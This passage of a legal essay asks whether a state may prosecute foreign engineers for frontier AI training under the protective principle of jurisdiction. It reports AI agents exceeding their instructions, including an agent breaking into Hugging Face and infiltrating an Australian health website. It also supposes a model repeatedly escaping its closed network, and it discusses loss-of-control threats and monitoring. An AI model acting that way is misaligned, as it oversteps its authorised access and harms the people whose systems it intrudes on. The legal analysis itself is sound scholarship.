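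The evidence on biological risk is thinner, but the worst case is more severe. Fattahi reports a finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. AI Governance Tracker records that several developers released general models in 2025 with precautionary safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This reflects the developers' uncertainty and does not show that the models do help. Would-be attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the report says that these barriers may still hold people back, though it is hard to assess how much. Many biological tools are specialised models much smaller than a frontier model, so a law about frontier training would not cover them.

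A third possible threat is a rival's bid for dominant AI, which needs no accident or criminal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will see such a bid as a threat to their survival and will sabotage the project if they have to. People worry most that AI could speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a decisive one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers some evidence for this. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results in one research benchmark about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they were close to the maximum score. By the measure of METR, a group that tests how long a task AI can complete, Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours.

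Research skill translates only partly into faster progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering is 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineers also wait for experiments to run and progress depends on computing power and data. At 1.2 times, a year's worth of progress takes ten months. A lead that grows at that pace worries a rival but does not quickly disarm it. Better models could make the estimate out of date.

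This third route also poses a legal problem for the claiming state. A model that obeyed its makers perfectly would be more useful to the host's armed forces, so a safety approval would not remove the threat. The claiming state would really be objecting to the host's growing strength. The International Court of Justice said in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that international law does not limit a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted a limit. A prediction that governments will feel threatened also does not prove that they are right, or that they may prosecute the engineers.

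### The sceptical case

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues against forecasts of sudden disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as earlier technologies did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools and give them real power. They think the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example in better network security. If they are right, the claiming state would protect itself better by strengthening its hospitals and power grid than by indicting foreign engineers. The very fast progress of models on tests since then doesn't refute their argument, which is about the gap between what a model can do and what it can bring about in the world.

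A less alarming reading of the 2026 incidents is that the companies gave capable agents live internet access and monitored them badly, a failure of containment that ordinary engineering can correct. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It has since cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity. In August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

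There is also some reason to distrust the companies' warnings, since calling a product dangerous can advertise its power. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both firms were releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares while they called the technology dangerous. But a company gains little from shelving a finished model or admitting that it broke into a government's website, so those actions deserve more weight than the warnings.

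Finally, AI progress could slow or plateau before 2030, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *International AI safety report 2026*. That possibility would help the company if the claiming state feared distant future models, but it does little to answer a fear about a run already under way.

The sceptics give reasons to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, but they do not show that it is zero. They also question whether training is the right thing to control. Both points affect the strength of the claim under the protective principle.

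### Expected deaths and a disputed number

Suppose the state claiming jurisdiction has 50 million inhabitants and fears a catastrophe that would kill five million of them. If a training run has a 1% chance of causing it, the expected number of deaths is 50,000. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected number is 500.

A training run with 50,000 expected deaths looks like an act of war, while one with 500 looks more like an ordinary hazard. A country of 50 million people where road accidents kill five in every 100,000 each year loses 2,500 people on its roads annually, and it does not accuse foreign carmakers of attacking its security. The two training runs differ only in the estimated probability of catastrophe, since the law, the company and the catastrophe itself are the same.

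Expected deaths are a crude measure for this purpose. Road accidents kill a fairly steady number of people and never endanger the state itself, whereas the catastrophe would probably spare everyone and might, very rarely, destroy the country. Since the protective principle concerns the survival of states, a government could reasonably give the rare disaster more weight than its average suggests. But if any non-zero chance of ruin were enough, the principle would also cover foreign virology laboratories and nuclear reactors. The visa cases set no minimum probability. (Standards of imminence, which might supply one, raise problems of their own.)

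Counting past disasters cannot settle how likely a training run is to cause a catastrophe. A hundred safe runs would rule out only risks above about 3% per run at the usual 95% confidence level, because a 3% risk would still produce a hundred safe runs about one time in twenty. Ruling out a risk of 0.01% would take about 30,000 safe runs. Even then, the earlier models would have been weaker than the new one, so their record might not apply to it.

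That leaves expert judgment, and experts disagree. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI specialist answered 12% and the median superforecaster about 2%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so the figures are old, but they show how widely careful people can disagree about the same evidence.

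Those forecasts also cover all AI for the rest of the century, while a prosecution concerns one run. If a thousand frontier runs shared the specialists' 12% equally, each would have a risk of 0.012%, or 600 expected deaths in the imagined country. The superforecasters' figure would give 100. The actual risk would be uneven, with the most capable runs presumably accounting for most of it. Even so, a person can believe that AI as a whole is extremely dangerous but that any given run probably isn't, so the claiming state would need evidence about the run it wants to punish.

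It would also have to consider what happens if the run stops. If a competitor would finish a similar model three months later, stopping the run would remove only a small part of the risk. The company could then argue that its own contribution is far below 1%, but every company in the race could make the same argument, and together they would still produce the danger.

### What governments have already done

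Governments treat advanced models as security matters. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. In late June, the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

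These measures help the claiming state in one respect, because if Washington considers a finished model sensitive enough for export controls, it cannot easily dismiss another government's security interest in the same technology as absurd. But the measures applied to American companies and restricted who could use existing models, so they are not examples of a state punishing training abroad. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives also complained that the decisions were ad hoc. If firms in Washington's own jurisdiction could not tell which models counted as a threat, a foreign engineer would be even less able to tell.

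Other governments have mostly chosen cooperation. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), Albanese said an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website, and he called the episode unacceptable. OpenAI apologised, promised to help Australia develop procedures for such incidents, and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to appear before Parliament. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute set out the controls it considers most urgent in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), but said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked states for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to Fortune (2026). These responses support the view that the interest is real, but they are little evidence that states think they are entitled to criminalise one another's training runs.

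### Whether the danger lies in training

Stealing a password is a crime even before the thief uses it, but a model in training is not yet a weapon anyone can use, and most of the feared harms would come later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's later use into internal deployment, by the company's own staff, and external deployment, by customers. It assigns different protections to each stage and treats research, which includes training, separately.

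Misuse by customers is mainly a risk of external deployment. A state that fears terrorists will use a model could ask the host to restrict its release, which would intrude much less than banning its creation. Theft is a risk even if the company never meant to sell the model, because a thief needs only a copy of the finished version. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies it makes during development. Good security at the host's data centre would meet much of the concern about theft, though a claiming state could argue that it is safer not to create the model at all.

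Loss of control does not depend on release either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses heavily for coding and for generating data but has no plans to release. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The AI Security Institute likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself".

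OpenAI's own conduct is stronger evidence. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. If the company had expected trouble only from customers, it would have had no reason to stop training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

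The proposal's focus on reinforcement learning matters because a model may run programs and use the internet during that stage. In pretraining, the earlier stage, it learns mainly by predicting text and takes no actions in the world. The direct danger from training therefore depends heavily on whether the developer isolates and monitors the model, and much less on how long the computers run. A law that forbade unmonitored reinforcement learning on live networks would match the dangerous conduct much more closely than the imagined law, which requires approval for any sufficiently large run.

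The claiming state's one good answer is that training is the last point at which a single decision can prevent a model from causing harm, because once the model exists, many people can misuse it, copy it or lose control of it. This is a strong practical argument for regulating training, but as a legal argument it is too broad. Making the chips is also a necessary step towards the same outcomes, and few people would call a chip factory a threat to every country that an AI model might one day harm.

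### The fit of a compute threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations makes the problem worse. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The imagined law would not have covered those models. It would also treat nearly identical runs differently. On the 100,000 chips described earlier, a run reaches the threshold after about 29 days, so an engineer who stopped after 28 would commit no offence and could have practically the same model.

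Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more of the dangerous runs but also many more harmless ones, and the right threshold would keep falling. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A fixed threshold in a criminal statute would soon be a poor measure of the danger that justified it.

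A capability test would fit the danger better. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed judging when a model reaches a threshold by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and by other tests. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold. Developers can plan a run's computation in advance, but they learn a model's abilities only as training proceeds, so a criminal law based on capability could make a run illegal partway through. Legislators could reduce this unfairness by requiring tests at set intervals and punishing only developers who continue training after a test shows that the model has reached the threshold.

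Under either kind of law, the claiming state would have trouble proving its case. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high, so a prosecutor who relied on outside estimates might charge engineers whose training run was below the legal threshold. Measuring capability requires access to the model, and unless its spies could get that access, the claiming state would depend on the company or the host state for evidence that the run was dangerous.

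## Whether a danger to everyone is an act against one state

Even if the claiming state has good evidence that a training run in the host state could cause a national catastrophe, the company can answer that the run endangers its own employees and their families as much as anyone in the claiming state, and that nobody at the company has targeted any state. Section 412 of the Restatement covers conduct "directed against" a state's security, and that phrase does not easily describe an accident that could affect the whole world.

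### What "directed against" describes

Other formulations are looser. Resar quotes a leading textbook on acts abroad that "affect" a state's security, and a monograph on conduct "damaging to" it. A dangerous training run could fit either description without being aimed at anyone. But both are scholars' summaries of a practice that mostly concerned spies and traitors, so it would be risky to read them as deliberately covering careless people.

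The national codes that Dickinson collected vary in the same way. The French code covered crimes that were *attentatoire* to the state's security (roughly, attacks on it). Colombia's code of 1890 covered acts, and even omissions, that "compromise" the peace and security of the republic. The 1883 resolution of the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, covered acts that amount to an *atteinte*, or injury, to a state's social existence and compromise its security. The 1931 version instead uses *attentat*, an attack, which narrows the principle if the scholars changed the word deliberately.

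None of these formulas can require hostility, though. Pizzarusso lied to the American consul in Montreal because she wanted to live in the United States, and most forgers want money. These offences are acts against a particular state because the offender deliberately does something to that state, such as lying to its official or copying its banknotes. So "directed against" probably refers to the object of the act rather than the motive.

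On a narrow reading of the protective principle, a state has jurisdiction only if the offender targets that state or something belonging to it. On a broad reading, a state has jurisdiction if the offender knowingly puts it in grave danger, however many other states are in the same danger.

### French money forged in Spain

Resar gives an example that shows what the narrow reading excludes. If somebody counterfeits French currency in Spain, France or Spain might prosecute, but Germany might not. Spain has jurisdiction because the crime happened there, and France because the money is French. German banks might lose money on the false notes, and a loss of confidence in the franc might hurt German exporters, but such knock-on losses do not make the forgery an act against Germany. (Under the 1929 counterfeiting convention, Germany might have to try a forger whom it had caught and could not extradite.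 It would then be helping to suppress a crime against France, not protecting itself.)

It is unclear which of these countries the claiming state resembles. If a developer builds a model to attack one state, that state is in France's position. If the model might harm everyone, either every state is in France's position or every state except the host is in Germany's. Resar's general statement supports the second answer. Where conduct in state A is threatening but "does not in any way target State B", she thinks A is arguably the right state to deal with it. This does little to protect B if A has approved the conduct.

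The example has since become more helpful to the claiming state. France, Spain and Germany now share a currency, so a person who forges euros in Canada injures all three at once and is still regarded as injuring each of them. A 2014 European Union directive requires each euro country to take jurisdiction over euro counterfeiting abroad, at least if the offender is in that country and is not extradited, or if the forged notes turn up there. An offence can therefore be against some twenty states at once. But those states had first agreed on a common currency and a common minimum definition of the crime, so a forger faces much the same prohibition in all of them. States have no such agreement about AI training.

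### Offences "committed against the State Party"

Two United Nations treaties contain a clause that looks like the protective principle. Article 42 of the 2003 Convention against Corruption allows a party to establish jurisdiction over an offence under the convention when "the offence is committed against the State Party". Article 22 of the cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, uses the same words (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025).

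Both articles also allow jurisdiction when the offence is committed "against a national" of the state, which helps to explain the clause. "Against" seems to refer to the victim, whether or not the offender targeted them. A thief who robs a Brazilian tourist has committed an offence against a Brazilian, even if the thief neither knew nor cared where the tourist came from. Similarly, if a hacker releases a program that spreads by itself and locks a thousand computers, including some at a finance ministry, the natural conclusion is that the offence was committed against that state among others, even though the hacker didn't choose the ministry.

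This gives the broad reading limited support. The conventions apply only to listed offences, such as bribery, embezzlement and breaking into computers, and generally only when they are committed intentionally. Neither convention lists training a model. Even the intrusions into Australian government websites in June 2026 probably would not qualify, because no person at OpenAI is known to have intended them. The word "victim" also suggests that something has already happened to the state, which is not the case when a model is still in training. But these gaps would not help the company much, because neither treaty excludes other criminal jurisdiction under a party's own law.

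Terrorism treaties use more precise wording. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing allows a state to claim jurisdiction when the financing was "directed towards or resulted in" certain attacks, for example on that state's embassies. If "directed towards" already covered money that merely led to an attack, the convention would not have needed "resulted in". Section 412 has only an equivalent of "directed towards". This comparison gives the company a good argument, although a restatement is not a treaty and may not have been worded as carefully. The narrow reading seems the safer account of the present law. The broad one is arguable, mainly because American judges have upheld jurisdiction over drug smugglers who were not targeting the United States.

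### Sabotage, recklessness and bad luck

The choice of reading matters only for some developers. Both readings cover a company that trains a model specifically to disable the claiming state's air defences. In *Khalje*, a failed visa fraud was enough for jurisdiction, which suggests that the claiming state could prosecute the company even if the model did not work.

In a hypothetical case, a company wants only to release a better product than its competitors. In tests, its half-trained model repeatedly breaks out of its closed network. The engineers warn their managers, who connect the next stage of training to the live internet anyway because building a better enclosure would take three weeks. The company is reckless because it knowingly accepts a serious danger for a poor reason. The broad reading covers the company, but the narrow reading does not, because the claiming state is no more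 its target than any other country.

A third company isolates the model, pays outsiders to attack its defences, and stops twice to fix what they find. The model escapes through an unknown flaw. Neither reading makes this an act against the claiming state, even if the damage is greater than anything the reckless company caused. Any legal remedy would be compensation. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers liability without fault and pooled compensation funds, which governments have used for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, as possible models for AI harm that crosses borders. These schemes do not require a finding that anyone acted against another party. But Tran also points out that no single state could remedy a catastrophe, so a compensation fund does not replace prevention.

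It is hard to distinguish a reckless company from a careful one by what each knows about the danger. The careful company has measured the risk and knows it is not zero, while a competitor that runs no tests knows less. If knowledge of danger were enough for jurisdiction, the broad reading would give developers a reason not to test. Criminal lawyers get around this problem by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, and by defining recklessness as taking a risk that was unreasonable in the circumstances. Applying that definition of recklessness requires someone to decide how much care is reasonable, and here the claiming state would be deciding it for a company in another country.

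The imagined statute treats all three companies alike because it punishes training above a threshold without the claiming state's approval. To rely on the broad reading, the legislature would have to add an element to the offence, such as knowingly exposing the state to a grave and unreasonable risk.

### One training run and nearly 200 laws

If a danger shared by all states gives the claiming state jurisdiction, it gives every other state jurisdiction too. The United Nations has 193 members, so a company in one of them could face the laws of 192 other states about the same run.

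The classic protective offences do not cause this difficulty. Almost every country forbids people abroad to forge its money, but each law protects a different currency, and a person can obey all of them by not forging any money. The same is true of laws against spying and visa fraud. Laws on a shared danger can conflict because they all regulate the same conduct.

Some of these laws would overlap without conflicting. If one country set its threshold at 10^26 operations and another at 10^25, a company could obey both by staying under the lower number. But if one government required the company to give its inspectors a copy of the half-trained model, and another, worried about theft, forbade giving a copy to any foreign government, the company could not obey both.

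Even compatible rules would be very restrictive when combined. Suppose each of the 192 governments requires its own approval, and each is 99% likely to give it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them approve is 0.99^192, or about 15%. Real governments copy one another, so the chance might be much higher, but a single refusal would make the run a crime somewhere. A government could refuse in order to protect its own AI industry from competition and describe the refusal as a safety decision.

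The safeguards in the Harvard draft would help only a little. Article 13 bars a state from trying a foreigner whom another state has already tried for substantially the same acts and has acquitted or punished. An engineer would therefore not face 192 prison sentences for one run. But the engineer would still have to know 192 laws beforehand, and the outcome could depend on which country made the arrest.

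The claiming state can fairly reply that a threat to all states is still a threat to each, just as a factory that poisons a river running through five countries harms all five. The narrow reading also fits poorly with the principle's purpose of self-protection, because a state would lose jurisdiction as the danger grew. The principle would cover a developer who aims a weak model at one government's computers, but not one who recklessly risks destroying every government.

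The reply is right about the danger, but rules of jurisdiction also have to settle which government may decide what another country's residents must do. Every state has a strong interest, so that interest doesn't help to choose among them. The euro countries made their overlapping claims workable by agreeing on what the crime was. Without a similar agreement for AI, the reply proves that each state has a stake in the run but doesn't settle whose rule the company should follow.

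### Acting alone to protect everyone

Some international lawyers think that a state should be able to act without such an agreement when nobody would act otherwise. Ryngaert's *Unilateral Jurisdiction and Global Values* (2015) argues for this in detail. International law depends heavily on consent, so a state can refuse to join a treaty and still benefit from other countries' restraint. If states that care about a common problem can regulate people in the territory of states that don't, the holdouts can no longer free-ride.

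On this view, a common interest can also be a national one. The European Union tried to make foreign airlines surrender emissions allowances for flights to and from its airports to protect a climate that everyone shares, but Ryngaert notes that Europe suffers from global warming too. In 2014, South Africa's Constitutional Court went further and ordered the police to investigate torture in Zimbabwe. It reasoned that torture is so grave that South Africa has a "substantial connection" to it wherever it happens. But torture is an international crime under a widely ratified treaty, so the case is closer to universal jurisdiction than to any claim a state could now make about AI training.

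Ryngaert distinguishes two kinds of common problem. Stopping climate change takes a combined effort by many countries, and no single emission causes it. Suppressing piracy or terrorism fails if even one country tolerates it, which economists call a "weakest link" problem. Ryngaert thinks the case for acting without consent is stronger for weakest-link problems. Preventing loss of control of an AI model seems to be one of them, because 192 careful governments might not be able to make up for one that let a reckless company proceed. But Ryngaert would relax the consent requirement partly because states have already outlawed piracy and terrorism. States have not outlawed the training of frontier AI models, and they disagree about how dangerous it is.

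Evidence from piracy also suggests that the fear of 192 prosecutions may be exaggerated. Any state may try a pirate, but Ryngaert cites a study that found 1,158 pirate attacks on the high seas between 1998 and 2009 and only 17 prosecutions by states with no link to the attack. Trials are expensive, and each government would rather leave them to another. Ryngaert concludes that making everyone responsible can be a "recipe for doing nothing", and that requiring a link to the case may produce more action because particular states then know that the job is theirs. AI might turn out differently, because a government could gain a lot by weakening a rival's leading AI company, whereas few gain anything by convicting a Somali pirate.

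Because Ryngaert prefers such a link, his work supports the claiming state less than it first appears to. Most of the regulatory examples involve a link to the regulating state: a ship enters its port, a plane lands at its airport, or a foreign bank trades with a local one. The company in the running example has no such link. Even a link may not be enough. In 2013, the legal service of the EU's Council objected to a proposed tax on financial transactions that would have reached foreign institutions dealing with European ones. It concluded that the tax would violate customary international law, partly because it would cover activities that were not liable to add to the risk of a financial crisis. A compute threshold that covers many harmless runs would be open to the same objection.

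Ryngaert also proposes limits that would ease the symmetry problem. A state could consult the foreigners whom its law affects, as the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body required the United States to do over its ban on shrimp caught by methods that killed sea turtles. It could also accept another country's rules as equivalent if they serve the same purpose adequately. If most governments accepted the host state's safety approval on those terms, the company might face three or four sets of rules instead of 192. But Ryngaert presents these limits mainly as ways to make unilateral action more legitimate, and admits that such action is in a "grey legal zone". The argument is more useful for deciding how a state should behave if it acts than for deciding whether the protective principle allows it to act.

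### The host state's duty to prevent harm

International law has mostly dealt with cross-border pollution by requiring the polluter's own government to control it, rather than by settling which foreign government may punish the polluter.

The leading case concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and timber in the state of Washington. The United States brought a claim against Canada rather than prosecuting the smelter's managers, and the two countries set up an arbitral tribunal, which awarded compensation in 1938. In its final decision of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause such injury in another, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the harm. It also imposed detailed monitoring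 requirements and emission limits on the smelter.

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied the same basic duty to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion. The court said that customary law requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This is a duty of due diligence, so a government has to make a proper effort but does not have to guarantee success. The court called the standard stringent and said that a government can breach it by failing to regulate private companies. The duty applies even though the harm comes from the combined emissions of many countries. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one is the court's fullest account of how a state's duty to its neighbours applies to a danger that everyone shares.

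An AI catastrophe would not necessarily be environmental harm, so the duty might not transfer directly. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted general articles on preventing cross-border harm, but limited them to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". An engineered pandemic or an explosion would presumably count, but a model emptying another country's bank accounts might not. The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 offers a broader basis. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters, and said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

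The Commission's articles suit AI well in one respect, because they define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A state's claim would not fail just because the state could show only a small chance of catastrophe.

If the duty does apply, the articles and the climate opinion suggest that the host state would have to make the company assess the danger to other countries before training began, and would need the expertise to check that assessment. It would have to license the run, enforce conditions such as isolation from live networks, and keep monitoring, because the danger can change during the run. It would also have to notify and consult the states at risk. Because this kind of danger threatens every state, the host would probably have to work through an international body. Other states would not get a veto. Under the Commission's articles, the host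 may go ahead if consultations fail, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

Proof would be harder than it was in the Trail Smelter case, where experts could measure the gas and inspect the damaged trees. The climate judges could rely on decades of agreed science. The International AI Safety Report finds the evidence on loss of control uncertain, so the host state could defend a permissive decision as reasonable. Approving a training run without any assessment would be much harder to defend.

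This approach avoids the problem of 192 rulebooks, because every state would be enforcing one duty against the host and not its own law against the company. It also puts the burden on the government that can actually send inspectors into the data centre. But it doesn't give the claiming state a criminal case against the engineers. The climate opinion describes the duty to protect the climate as one that each state owes to all the others, which means that even a state without special damage can complain of a breach. As Ryngaert points out, a duty of that kind does not by itself give other states jurisdiction over the individuals involved. (American courts did later apply American environmental law to the Trail smelter's owner, over slag that had washed down the river. But that was a civil case about contamination already lying on American soil.)

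The host's duty matters to the protective principle because the principle rests on the assumption that host states will not fulfil such duties. In December 1934, after an assassin killed the king of Yugoslavia in Marseilles, the Council of the League of Nations declared that every state must "neither encourage nor tolerate" political terrorism on its territory. Dickinson cited that resolution a year later but considered such duties too vague to rely on, and called protective jurisdiction indispensable "unless and until" states recognised them much more clearly. By that reasoning, a claiming state's position is strongest when the host has approved a run without looking into the danger, and weaker when the host has assessed the run, consulted other governments and imposed serious conditions.

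## Training that is lawful where it takes place

When a host state assesses a training run and approves it, the company's staff can reasonably assume they may go ahead. If the claiming state later arrests one of them, it will be punishing something that the person's own government allowed. The Harvard group wrote the liberty proviso into Article 7 for cases like this. But the proviso protects fewer people than its name suggests, and the group proposed it as new law.

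### Silence, permits and guaranteed liberties

The proviso was a compromise between the countries that claimed the widest protective jurisdiction and the reluctant ones, chiefly Britain and the United States. Dickinson offered it "not as a restatement of existing practice".

Under the compromise, a foreigner has no defence merely because the act broke no local law, but has a complete defence if local law guaranteed the freedom to do it. Dickinson's reason for the defence is that a prosecution would "victimize the individual" for something the local state should answer for, if anyone should.

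The drafters were thinking mainly of speech, the press and public assembly. Italy's penal code of 1930 set a minimum of five years in prison for spreading misleading news in wartime that might depress the public spirit. Under the proviso, Italy could not have freely applied that rule to a newspaper editor in London. The drafters were also thinking of French wartime practice. A French military court had sentenced Captain Urios, a Spanish merchant officer, to twenty years for corresponding with France's enemies while he was in Spain. Dickinson thought that claims like this already went beyond what international law permitted, so a small part of the proviso may restate existing law.

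In Dickinson's account, a guarantee can come from a constitution, a statute or an authoritative court decision. The mere absence of AI legislation in a host state therefore gives its companies no defence under the proviso. A constitution that protects scientific research might give them one if the local courts agreed that training a model counts as research. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is closer to what the drafters described. It lets the state government restrict people's lawful use of computing resources only where a compelling interest makes this necessary.

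A permit to train is harder to classify. A licence to run a chlorine plant lifts a ban, but regulators can usually suspend it, and few people would say that the law guarantees a freedom to make chlorine. A discretionary training permit is likewise probably not a "liberty guaranteed" under the proviso's wording. A permit that the company could demand as of right, and defend in court against its own government, is closer to one. The proviso's purpose favours the company more than its wording does. If the host state should answer for what its constitution protects, it should arguably also answer for a training run that its officials examined and approved.

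Resar objects that the proviso would force legislatures to track foreign criminal laws and pass "blocking statutes" to turn whatever another country had outlawed into a right. The state claiming jurisdiction would object that a host wanting to attract AI companies could guarantee the freedom to train in a one-sentence statute, and every other country would then lose protective jurisdiction over those companies. Both objections have force, because jurisdiction would depend heavily on how the host's legislature happened to phrase its law.

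The 1965 Restatement would have protected the company better because it required that the conduct be generally recognized as a crime. Unapproved training would not meet that condition, even if the host state had no AI law. Section 412, as H2O reproduces it, contains neither safeguard. Resar also reports that defenders of Hong Kong's 2020 security law, at a government legal forum, claimed protective jurisdiction even over conduct that the local state approves or supports. The company could cite the proviso as a respected proposal, but not as a binding rule.

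### Acts that local law requires

Article 14 of the Harvard draft bars a state from punishing a foreigner for an act or omission that local law required. A permit allows training but doesn't require it, so the article would not protect the company in the running example. The article would protect the company if the host's defence ministry used emergency powers to order it to finish the run.

The article could also excuse a company's refusal to cooperate. If the host state forbids companies to give foreign governments copies of their models, the claiming state could not punish a company for withholding a copy from its inspectors. It could still punish the company for the training, because the company could have obeyed both governments by not training the model.

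Dickinson found few precedents for Article 14 but thought the idea "so obviously just" that states would accept it. In contrast, the 1922 Washington treaty on submarines would have allowed states to try sailors for unlawful attacks on merchant ships even if they were acting on a superior's orders, but it never came into force. The Nuremberg Charter of 1945 covered crimes against humanity whether or not they broke the law of the country where they happened. Obeying local law therefore does not excuse the gravest international crimes, but training a model is not an international crime.

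### Maier's argument and the case of the spy

The law professor Harold Maier defended protective jurisdiction over acts that the local government does not regulate. In a passage that Resar quotes, he wrote that without it every state would be "at the mercy of every person acting in every other state" whenever the local government had no interest of its own in stopping that person.

A serious objection to any defence based on local law is that a government that licenses a dangerous activity may be neglecting other states' interests more than one that has never considered it. The host may also gain taxes, jobs and military power from the training run, while other countries bear much of the risk. If the host's approval were a complete defence, the claiming state would lose jurisdiction in the cases where it could least rely on the host. Even the Harvard draft would let state A prosecute residents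 of state B who printed A's money under a B law that allowed it.

Espionage is an even better example for the claiming state. Resar calls it a canonical protective offence and notes that foreign governments typically sponsor it. A spy's own government may order, pay for and honour the spying, and the country that catches the spy will still prosecute. Read literally, Article 14 would protect an intelligence officer who hacked into A's defence ministry from an office in B because B's law required it. A would be unlikely to accept that defence.

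But spies know whose secrets they are stealing and that the victim forbids it. Governments also expect other states to punish their agents, since nearly all of them punish foreign spies while employing their own. Espionage proves that local approval cannot always defeat protective jurisdiction, but approval may still matter when the accused, such as an engineer working openly on a licensed commercial product, had no target and no reason to expect a foreign prosecution.

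### Knowing that a foreign law applies

Under criminal law's principle of legality, nobody should be punished under a rule that did not apply at the time of the act. Lawyers usually raise the principle against retroactive statutes, but Colangelo (2011), in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law*, extends it to where a law applies and calls this "geographic legality". If A's law did not reach a person in B when that person acted, A cannot make it apply later by arresting the person at an airport.

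Colangelo gives the example of Germany's hate speech laws, which do not apply to Americans talking to one another in the United States. If one of those Americans later flew to Berlin, Germany could not prosecute them for the earlier conversation. Doing so would be unfair to the speaker and would intrude on US sovereignty.

Colangelo accepts the protective principle as a valid basis for jurisdiction, so a forger of A's passports has no complaint about geographic legality. For AI training, the argument becomes partly circular, because the engineers had legal notice if the principle covered their run, and no court has decided whether it does. They could read the claiming state's statute, take good legal advice and still not know whether it bound them. The first defendants would have the strongest complaint, because no court would have settled the point before their trial.

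If the claiming state publishes its statute in the host's language, and its ambassador hands the company's chief executive a letter before training starts, the chief executive can no longer plead ignorance of the statute. On the 100,000 chips described earlier, the run crosses the threshold after about 29 days. A letter on day 20 would therefore leave the company about nine days to stop or apply for approval, while a letter on day 30 would arrive after the run had crossed the threshold.

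A warning cannot create jurisdiction. If it could, any government could extend its criminal law to anyone by sending them a letter. A warning removes the unfairness of surprise only if the claiming state already had the power to legislate. It also does not answer the objection from self-determination, that the company's staff had no say in making the law. The Eleventh Circuit thought a clear statute gave the crew of the *Rosangel* enough notice, but drug smugglers know that they are breaking the law almost everywhere, while a licensed engineer has good reason to believe that the work is lawful.

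### Joyce, Neumann and the missing tie

Some older courts looked for a tie between the accused and the state. In *Joyce v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1946), the House of Lords considered the case of William Joyce, an American by birth who had lived in Ireland and then England since he was about three. In 1933 he got a British passport by claiming to come from Galway. He renewed it for the last time on 24 August 1939, left for Germany, and broadcast Nazi propaganda in English.

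Joyce's lawyers argued that a foreigner owed allegiance to Britain only while physically there, and that British courts could not try foreigners for acts abroad except for piracy and crimes on British ships. The Lords upheld his conviction for treason, holding that a foreigner with a British passport enjoys the Crown's protection and commits treason by helping its enemies before renouncing that protection. Lord Porter dissented because he thought the jury should have decided whether Joyce's allegiance had lasted.

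In *Rex v. Neumann*, decided the same year, a South African court tried a German for treason committed abroad. Resar reports that Neumann lived permanently in South Africa, had joined its armed forces and sworn an oath, and had left only temporarily. His tie to the country was much stronger than a passport obtained by fraud.

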